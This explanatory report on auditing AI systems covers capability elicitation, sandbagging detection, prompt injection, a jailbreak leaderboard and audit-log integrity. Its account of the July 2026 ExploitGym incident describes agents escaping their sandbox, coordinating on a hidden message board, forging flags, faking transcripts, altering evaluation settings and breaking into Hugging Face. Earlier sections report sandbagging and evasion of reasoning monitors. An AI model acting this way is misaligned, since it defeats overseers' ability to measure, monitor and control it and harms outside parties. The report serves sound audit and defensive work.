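These two quantities can differ widely. A company relying on a system needs to know what it does reliably. If the purchasing agent reads each invoice correctly with probability 97% and receives 100 a day, it will get through a whole day without an error less than 5% of the time. Someone assessing danger needs to know what a system can do even occasionally. If a model breaks into a network on only 3% of attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

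Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts on the small British test network. That success rate would be poor for a product, but a single success was enough to show that the model was capable of succeeding.

Most benchmarks test models near the upper limit of their abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests basic abilities with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once on every group. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the score for succeeding at least once was 7.6 to 80.1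 percentage points higher than the score for succeeding consistently.

The exam shows that a model can have high single-try accuracy and still be unreliable. It does not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a starting question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a warning for a company whose agent reads scanned invoices.

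To find the most a model can do, testers have to work at elicitation, which can include allowing more attempts or more time to reason. How well these methods work depends on the task. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text, so a tester who tried only that might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do a visual task.

Testers can't prove that they have found the highest score a system can reach, but they can check whether the score is still rising. If a hacking score rises from 40% to 55% and then to 68% with each doubling of the computing budget, they have no grounds for calling 68% the limit. An auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should try at least as hard as a plausible attacker would, and report what the testers tried and where they stopped.

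### Whether the model tried

A model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. An operator might instruct a model to fail questions about weapons, for example, or training might have rewarded a model for appearing less capable than it is. Either way, more attempts and better tools may not reveal what the model can do.

A model that recognises it is being tested (test awareness) could also behave differently. Tests often differ from ordinary use in ways a model could notice, such as a company with an implausible name or a mailbox containing only five emails. Test awareness doesn't prove underperformance, since the model could still do its best. But it makes underperformance harder to catch, because the model could hold back only when it recognises a test.

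Evidence about both comes largely from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These can include outside work. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers a METR report on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An auditor therefore can't take the absence of suspicious reasoning as proof that Astra tried on capability tests, though these findings don't establish that it underperformed.

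Another approach is to look for odd patterns in the answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from human testing and applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. The probability that a model passes a question is:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but the difficulty comes from how other models answered rather than how long humans took.

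Once the researchers know how hard each question is, they can judge whether a set of answers is plausible. If a model of a given ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy question and a 20% chance of passing a hard one, it will pass only the easy one with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and only the hard one with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the first is 36 times as likely. A "person-fit" test applies this reasoning to all the answers and flags patterns that are too improbable for the model's estimated ability.

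Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on 196 harmful requests, where a model passes by refusing. They told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models were therefore making themselves look safer than usual, which is only a proxy for hiding a skill. The researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model became more cautious | Runs that the person-fit test flagged |
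|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 |
| On every question | 11 of 31 |

The test caught at least 80% of the selective cases under each of the three wordings of the instruction. It missed most of the uniform cases because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary cautious model. A second test, which compares the model's current ability estimate with an older one, caught 84% of those. Together the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three situations. The second test works only if the auditor has an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally.

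A flag from the person-fit test is a reason to investigate but does not prove underperformance. If one model in 100 were holding back selectively, and the test flagged 90% of those models and 10% of the rest, an auditor who screened 1,000 models would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99. Only about one flag in twelve would be right.

The experiment is also small, with 10 or 11 runs for each combination of wording and situation, and the models were following a simple instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test a model trained to evade detection. Such a model might fail the hardest questions first, giving the same pattern of answers as a less able model, which person-fit would not flag.

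### Whether it is the same model

The tested model can differ from the deployed one even when both have the same weights. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hacking score for Mythos is evidence about the underlying model, but it doesn't show what a user could get Fable to do.

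A service can also change a model's weights without notice, by rounding them or substituting a cheaper model under the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect this from the answers alone. They compared 16 hosted models with stored answers to 500 questions each. This "response fingerprint" correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two listings that appeared to serve the same weights.

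Fingerprints work because models with similar scores still get different questions wrong. A 40-question ability test could not separate 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models compared, but even those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions.

A hosted model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so an auditor first has to measure its normal variation. The typical model gave inconsistent answers on 2.8% of questions according to one automatic grader and 25% according to another. One service's answers differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. Something had changed, but an auditor couldn't tell from the answers whether it was the weights, the settings or the software around them.

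Matching fingerprints show that a service still behaves like the one the auditor tested, but they do not prove that it runs the same weights. They are also no help if the stored answers came from the wrong model.

### What an auditor can check from outside

Query access, suitable tasks and competent graders are often enough to show that a system can do something, without any findings on openness or security. An auditor who concludes that it can't has to defend all four assumptions, and each eventually needs evidence from outside capability testing.

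Epoch's study shows that outsiders don't need to see inside a model to test whether its benchmark scores match its performance on real work. But they can't tell from queries alone whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. Kelly and colleagues reduced that risk by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of their exam. This protection lasts only while the other questions stay secret, which depends partly on security.

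Anyone who can query a model can show, by getting a better result, that earlier testers did too little to elicit its capabilities. To find out what the model could do after retraining, an auditor needs its weights or a developer willing to retrain it.

The person-fit test can check for some underperformance using queries to the model and published question difficulties. If the underperformance is uniform or more skilful, an auditor may need older results, training records or access to the model's internal activity. An agent that can reach the grading code in the test environment may also be able to change its own score. A fingerprint can reveal from outside that a model has been swapped, but to know which file a server is running, an auditor has to rely on the security of that server and its records.

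An auditor with private access can see much of this evidence without anyone else seeing it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but can't judge whether another interpretation fits the evidence better.

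## Runtime security: testing a system that is running

A capability test measures what a system can do when the people running it want it to succeed. Once the system is in use, other people may try to make it do something else. Runtime security covers how well the system resists these attacks, and whether it stays within the limits set by its operator when nobody is attacking.

Runtime security, which concerns whether a running system stays within its permissions, is easy to confuse with model behaviour, which concerns whether the model would refuse a bad request. If a hostile invoice gets the purchasing agent's model to order an oversized payment and the payment check blocks it, the model has failed to refuse but the system has stayed within its permissions. Runtime security also differs from ordinary information security, which covers, among other things, whether an intruder could steal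 the model's weights, a risk that would matter even if the agent never ran.

An auditor can only test whether an agent stays within its permissions if someone has defined them. OpenAI describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol was looking for a way into a simulated network. It reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside companies. The institute classed these actions as unsanctioned, but said one possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

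### How a document can redirect an agent

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only content. A hostile sentence in a document or web page can therefore change what an agent does next, which is called prompt injection. The purchasing agent has to read each invoice to find the amount, so an attacker can attempt this by sending it an invoice, without needing a password.

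An injection causes harm only if the hostile text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the rest of the system lets the action through. Permissions limit which tools and data the agent can use. If it can look up only one supplier at a time, for example, a single bad instruction can't make it retrieve the whole register. Isolation keeps the agent in a closed environment, or sandbox, where it can reach other computers only through routes the operator has opened. Filters check incoming text and outgoing actions and stop whatever looks hostile. Monitoring alerts staff to odd behaviour so that they can prevent further harmful payments, though it can't reverse one already made.

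Permissions and isolation can still work after a prompt injection has succeeded. Filters often rely on another model, which may also be wrong. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review actions that need elevated permissions and either block them or ask the user.

A defence can also exist without working. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described a case involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default can send data only to a list of approved internet domains. The list is meant to stop an injection from sending a user's files to a stranger, but the security firm Prompt Armor found a way to get the files out. An auditor who had only confirmed that the list existed would have missed the flaw.

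### Measuring resistance to attack

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets a result the tester defined beforehand. If 4 out of 200 hostile invoices make the purchasing agent email its supplier list to a stranger, the rate is 2%.

The protection a 2% success rate gives depends on the attacker's budget, which includes money, time, skill and knowledge of the defences. If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, the attacker can expect to spend c/p before succeeding. At one euro per invoice, that is 50 euros, very little for a list worth thousands. If the company blocks a sender after one suspicious invoice, each attempt costs far more, and the same 2% gives much better protection.

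The rate also depends on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. Testers write fixed attacks in advance and run them unchanged against every system, which makes the comparison fair and easy to repeat. But a developer can block those attacks without making the system much harder to break in other ways. An adaptive attacker sees what fails and changes the next attempt, as real attackers do. Fixed attacks can therefore give good evidence that a system is weak, but much poorer evidence that it is strong.

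Testers also need to measure how much the defences reduce the agent's usefulness, since an agent that rejects every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose a filter cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2% but also stops 3% of legitimate invoices. At 100 invoices a day, staff would handle about three more by hand, which is probably worth it, but if the filter stopped 30%, someone would probably turn it off.

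Tests of security and usefulness have to use the same settings. Otherwise an audit could combine the agent's accuracy measured without the filter and its security measured with it, and the combined results would not describe any system in use.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares how well the leading models resist jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the safeguards should prevent. The study sent the models chat messages and did not run them as agents, so its results show how well a service's safeguards resist a hostile user, but not whether an agent would follow malicious instructions in an invoice.

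The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as role-play and appeals to false authority, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced tester. The test set had 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on a few requests, then ran only the promising combinations on the full set.

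A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains. The costs in the table are estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
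| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyber requests alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok would cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The attacker's skill affected the success rate more than the choice between the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. Random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok and 1.8% against Gemini, a 3.5-fold difference. The expert's attacks succeeded 77% of the time against Grok and 46% against Gemini, about 12 and 26 times as often as random ones. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

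The zeros for Claude and GPT are harder to interpret. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks, which is why the $14,000 is a minimum. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run at this scale.

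The automatic graders probably made the counts too low. Checked against human judgements of 600 answers, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. If that biology rate held throughout, even a jailbreak that worked every time would have scored about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The graders may well miss fewer of the most blatant answers, but a count of zero in biology is still somewhat uncertain.

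FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It would require developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably produces help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI acknowledges that the standard sets a low bar, but a model that fails it is open to attacks that competitors already defend against. To help developers meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including separate input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

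A pass also applies only to the version tested. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found with the expert's attacks fell from 10 to 0 in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since the tests.

### Telling resistance from weakness

An injection can fail because the agent ignored the hostile instruction, or because the agent tried to obey and couldn't manage it. Both count as failed attacks, but only the first shows resistance. In simplified form:

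P(attack succeeds) = P(agent follows the instruction) × P(agent completes the task, if it follows)

Suppose two purchasing agents each have an attack success rate of 4%. The first follows 4% of hostile instructions and always completes them. The second follows 80% but completes only 5% of those, because it often loses track of the steps. If a better model raises the second agent's completion rate to 90%, its attack success rate rises to 72%, even though it follows no more hostile instructions than before.

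A control task helps distinguish an agent that resists an attack from one that can't do what the attacker asks. The tester gives the agent the same task as a legitimate instruction, in a copy of the system where it can do no harm. If the agent completes the control task only 5% of the time, the tester can learn almost nothing about its resistance from a 4% attack success rate. With a 95% completion rate, the agent probably followed only about 4% of the hostile instructions (0.04 ÷ 0.95).

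This estimate assumes that the agent is as good at the task during an attack as in the control, which may be wrong because the injected task competes with the one the agent was already doing. The agent might also refuse the control task because it looks harmful. The tester can make refusal less likely by using invented suppliers and a test mailbox. It also helps to record attempts as well as completed attacks, since an email sent to a mistyped address still shows that the agent obeyed the injected instruction.

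The leaderboard has a similar problem. Its graders counted an answer as harmful only if it contained at least half of a list of harmful details, so a model that was willing to help but knew too little would look secure. This is unlikely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, which are among the most capable models, but it could matter for smaller ones.

Interpreting a low attack success rate therefore requires evidence from a capability assessment about whether the agent could have carried out the attacks. A high rate doesn't require this evidence, because the successful attacks already show that the agent can carry them out.

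### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's capability tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

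The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI ran the test without its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox with no direct internet access, but all could install software from an internal store called Artifactory.

OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the store. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff linked the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team decided it didn't need to stop the run. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

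On 8 July agents set up a new message board in the store. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of them then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, fake their transcripts or replace the target programs with easier ones.

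By 9 July agents had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the store. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They copied private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

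When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, found the connection on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

That alert concerned a further breach on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some of the agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later account, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

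The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. If that is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

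The reports also differ on the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions in about 7%, although only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. An outside reader can't check whether they are, which is one reason auditors want tamper-evident logs.

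OpenAI also set the period that the outside investigation covered. That period ended on 13 July, so the investigation did not include the breach of 19 July. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but acknowledge that they might have missed some.

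The incident is weaker evidence about the security of OpenAI's products, which have safeguards that the test left out. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. The reviewing model in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, but they fit the general point that a security finding applies only to the system as the auditor tested it.

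Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in its earlier security incidents.

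In those earlier incidents, a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet, and Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. The scan missed a fourth because it left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. For an auditor, having complete records can matter as much as reading them carefully.

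### What a breach does to a capability score

An ExploitGym score is evidence of hacking ability only if an agent that can't exploit the program is unlikely to produce the flag. That condition no longer held once the agents could generate flags without solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check the agents expected, so a forged flag would have passed. For example, a model that could solve 300 of the 898 tasks honestly would score 33%, but it could have raised its score to 55% by forging flags for the 198 tasks no model has solved.

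The agents may not have inflated their scores in this way. Some warned others not to look at the forged flags in case the scorer noticed. OpenAI also found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to any of the 198 tasks, which suggests that the agents did not submit forged flags for them. If so, the scores were safe because the agents misjudged what the scorer could notice, not because the test was secure.

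The breach could also have made some scores too low. To gather information for the group, some agents risked failing their own tasks, for example by trying to take down the program they were supposed to exploit. Their failures are poor evidence that they couldn't solve those tasks.

The break-in is strong evidence of hacking ability, however unreliable the test scores are, because the agents could not have got into a real company's servers by forging a flag. But it shows what hundreds of cooperating agents could do without the usual safeguards, not what one agent could do alone.

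The breach of 19 July raises a more basic problem. If agents can change a test's settings, the score may come from a different test than the one the auditor thinks took place. The auditor would need to find out which runs the changes affected, then discard those runs or repeat them in a clean environment.

Many security failures don't invalidate a capability score. If the purchasing agent leaks the supplier list, its measured accuracy on invoices is still valid. But the score does depend on the security of the test environment, especially whether the agent could reach the answers, the scorer, the records or other agents. Whoever measures capability has to check this, even if another auditor is responsible for the security of the finished product. These checks matter most for the most capable systems, because a weak agent is unlikely to be able to change its own score.

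## Compliance evidence: what a record can and cannot prove

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked mostly from transcripts, and the agents had faked parts of some of them. Compliance auditors also depend on records, because they have to establish what happened in the past. To find out whether staff approved a payment last March, for example, an auditor has to use whatever records the system and its operator kept, and those records can be genuine without settling the question.

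### Whether a control exists, runs and works

The manufacturing company requires a member of staff to approve any payment above 5,000 euros before the money leaves, and it relies on the payment check to enforce this. A settings file containing the 5,000-euro limit is evidence that the check exists. Log entries showing that the check ran before each of October's 2,000 payments are evidence that it operated. Neither proves that it worked, because the check might ignore the currency and pass an invoice for 4,900 pounds, which is worth more than 5,000 euros.

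Evidence that a control worked is the hardest to get. Bank statements showing no unapproved payments above the limit are a good sign, but they would look the same if no large invoice had arrived that month. The auditor can search the log for payments that the check blocked, or submit a test invoice for 50,000 euros. Submitting a test invoice is a security test, so this part of a compliance finding relies on the methods used to assess runtime security.

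Internal auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI developers and pairs typical documents with a test of each. For a company's safety framework, the auditor looks for recorded cases in which the framework led the company to stop or change a release. For a report on attack tests, the auditor checks whether the fixes dealt with the cause of each failure or only blocked the testers' prompts. A framework that has never changed a decision may still be useful, since perhaps no model has come near its limits, but an auditor can't tell from the document alone whether anyone would follow it.

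### How much evidence, and of what kind

Financial auditors look for evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant to the claim and comes from a reliable source. Auditors of management systems similarly look for evidence that is verifiable and relevant to the audit criteria.

The number of records an auditor needs to check depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out. Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the year's payments above 5,000 euros at random and finds an approval for each. If 11% of all those payments lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still show no missing approvals about 5% of the time. If the auditor instead checked 60 payments and found an approval for each, they could rule out a failure rate above 5% with about the same confidence.

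A larger sample can't make up for irrelevant evidence or an unreliable source. Ten thousand payments of 200 euros don't show whether staff approve the large ones. A bank statement is better evidence of what the company paid than the agent's own summary, because the agent can't write to the bank's records.

Gomez and colleagues explain that an audit report normally offers "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. Some standards also allow "limited assurance" when the auditor did less work or had restricted access. Either kind of report can state "we found no breach", so a reader needs to know which level of assurance the auditor gave.

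### Five conditions for an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. In that verdict, the auditor has to identify the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible and what protects the record from alteration, each of which depends on a different condition.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the purchasing agent's record could fall short |
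|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log notes an email to a supplier but omits its text. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows a successful payment but omits two blocked attempts just before it. |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | The log shows every payment but has no field for approvals. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but omits the employee who gave it the order. |
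| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit old entries without leaving a trace. |

A count of logged events would hide some of these gaps, so Nian and colleagues measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details recorded for each one. A log that records every payment but only its time scores 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. For context, they measure the size of the gap as well as the share of phases covered, because a log that covers nine of ten phases of a task may have missed a single step or a thousand.

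Nian and colleagues hold that each of the five conditions can fail while the others are met, but they give no example for action recoverability. It can fail alone only in a narrow case, such as when the record omits the text of an email that an investigator wants but no company rule covers. Every rule can still be checked without that text. If the company then adds a rule about what the agent may tell suppliers, the same omission also causes policy checkability to fail.

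This follows from how the conditions depend on one another. An auditor can't check a rule against actions or phases that are missing from the record, so policy checkability depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage. Responsibility attribution doesn't depend on policy checkability, since an auditor may know who ordered a payment without knowing whether it broke a rule. All four depend on evidence integrity. The test of separate failure is therefore little help in deciding whether one auditor could assess policy checkability while another assessed the log's integrity. The first auditor's finding would be provisional until the second had finished.

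### A log without approvals

Suppose the purchasing agent produces this log:

| Time | Action | Supplier | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Pay invoice 2201 | Berg Metals | €1,200 | Paid |
| 10:02 | Pay invoice 2207 | Lindo Tools | €7,800 | Paid |
| 11:30 | Pay invoice 2215 | Berg Metals | €12,400 | Paid |

To check the rule on large payments, the auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, the approver's name and the time of approval. The log has only the amount and the time of payment. It would look the same whether the company had properly approved both large payments or neither, so the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

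Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition about rules that a program can check. Let N be the set of fields that a rule needs, and R(s) the set of fields that the log preserves about step s. The log can settle the rule only if

N ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are all the steps whose records could help decide it. In words, every field the rule needs must appear somewhere in the relevant records. If one field appears in none of them, the combined set lacks it too, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. Logging more payments in the same format doesn't help.

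The proof takes a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definition, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. But the practical effect is large because many rules may need the same field. If the log doesn't record approvals, the auditor also can't check that approval came before payment, that nobody approved their own order, or that only managers approved sums above 10,000 euros. If the company has 12 rules and four need the approver's name, the auditor can use the log to settle at most eight, or 67%.

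The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a verdict. If the log recorded an approval only for invoice 2207, the combined set would contain the approval fields and the formula would no longer rule out a verdict, but the auditor still couldn't judge invoice 2215. The condition is also stricter than ordinary auditing in one respect, because missing fields make the whole rule undecidable, while an auditor can still clear the 1,200-euro payment after seeing that it needed no approval.

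"Undecidable" here means that this log can't settle the question, though other evidence might. The auditor could ask for the emails in which staff approved the two large payments, and those might be enough if the auditor can establish that nobody wrote them after the audit began. No analysis of the log can recover a field that the software never saved. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical signals in the text that agents write, so that an investigator can later identify which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. But it can't show whether a person approved a payment, and somebody has to install it before anything goes wrong.

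### What the measurements cover

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to show that these gaps matter in practice. Their own scanner, which examines code without running it, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

These findings are about security, and the scan didn't measure any of the five conditions. Nian and colleagues use the findings as indirect evidence, arguing that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. Their argument is plausible, but a project could have many such flaws and still write excellent logs to a separate, well-protected server.

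The number of real flaws is also uncertain. Nian and colleagues call the scan a conservative lower bound, but only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version on another project, OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as probable false alarms. At that rate, only about 60 of the 617 findings in the six projects would remain. The rate may well be lower in those projects, because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges, which set off many of the alarms.

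The other widely quoted figure is a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which Nian and colleagues measured over 1,000 consecutive actions using Aegis, a program from the same group. Aegis intercepts each action an agent attempts, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the decision. For 99% of the actions, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically needs between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

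This is good evidence that the need for speed doesn't justify poor logs. It doesn't include the time a person takes to review a held action, which could be hours, or the cost of storing the records and protecting the private data in them. It also doesn't show that the records are complete. Aegis records only actions that pass through it, and it is more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of people and programs that led to the action.

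Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a program that misses 6% of attacks would still block all 48 about 5% of the time. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions in a complete audit of one working system.

### Integrity and coverage

A record has integrity if nobody could have altered it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade this from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At level 1, the system only adds entries, so nobody can delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry also carries a digest of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. Changing an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider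 verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. A company can't add this protection retroactively. If it signs its October log in December, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since December.

A record's coverage, meaning how much of what happened it describes, is a separate matter. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) illustrates the difference with measurements from a company that records the contents of public web pages. The company's program read at most 8,388,608 bytes of each response. If a response was longer, the program computed a digest of only the part it had read. The digest was correct, and the company could have signed it and had an outside witness confirm it, but it would still have been evidence only about the beginning of the response.

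The company made 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses and had to exclude 82 addresses because the program might have read only part of the response. At 74 of them, the response was exactly as long as the program's limit, which strongly suggests that the program had cut it off. The other eight responses were compressed files that the program had cut off at the limit and that expanded beyond it when opened.

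In the same data, page length is an example of irrelevant evidence. Of the 298 pages whose digest changed between two visits, 294 stayed exactly the same length. An auditor who compared lengths would have had an authentic record for every page but missed almost 99% of the changes.

Better protection against tampering would not have prevented either problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose that every important record carry a statement of its scope, specifying whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the observer left out and why. If the scope is unknown, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains. For the purchasing agent, the statement might read: "All payments from 1 to 31 October; export complete; excludes refunds, which another system handles."

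The auditor can't check whether such a statement is true from the log alone. A chain of digests shows if someone has removed an entry from the middle of the log, but a log that lacks its last nine days may still look consistent unless someone else kept a copy of the latest digest. The chain also can't reveal a payment that the agent never logged. To find one, an auditor could compare the log with the bank statement. If the digests all match but the log has 2,000 payments and the bank statement has 2,013, then 13 are missing from the log.

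A gap of this kind is why Anthropic's first scan for security incidents missed one of them.

### What current rules accept as evidence

The EU AI Act is the most detailed of the current rules, but several of its most relevant duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The dates for the EU rules below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026) describes the American audit laws.

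| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 to listed uses and from August 2028 to regulated products | Automatic logs and technical documentation |
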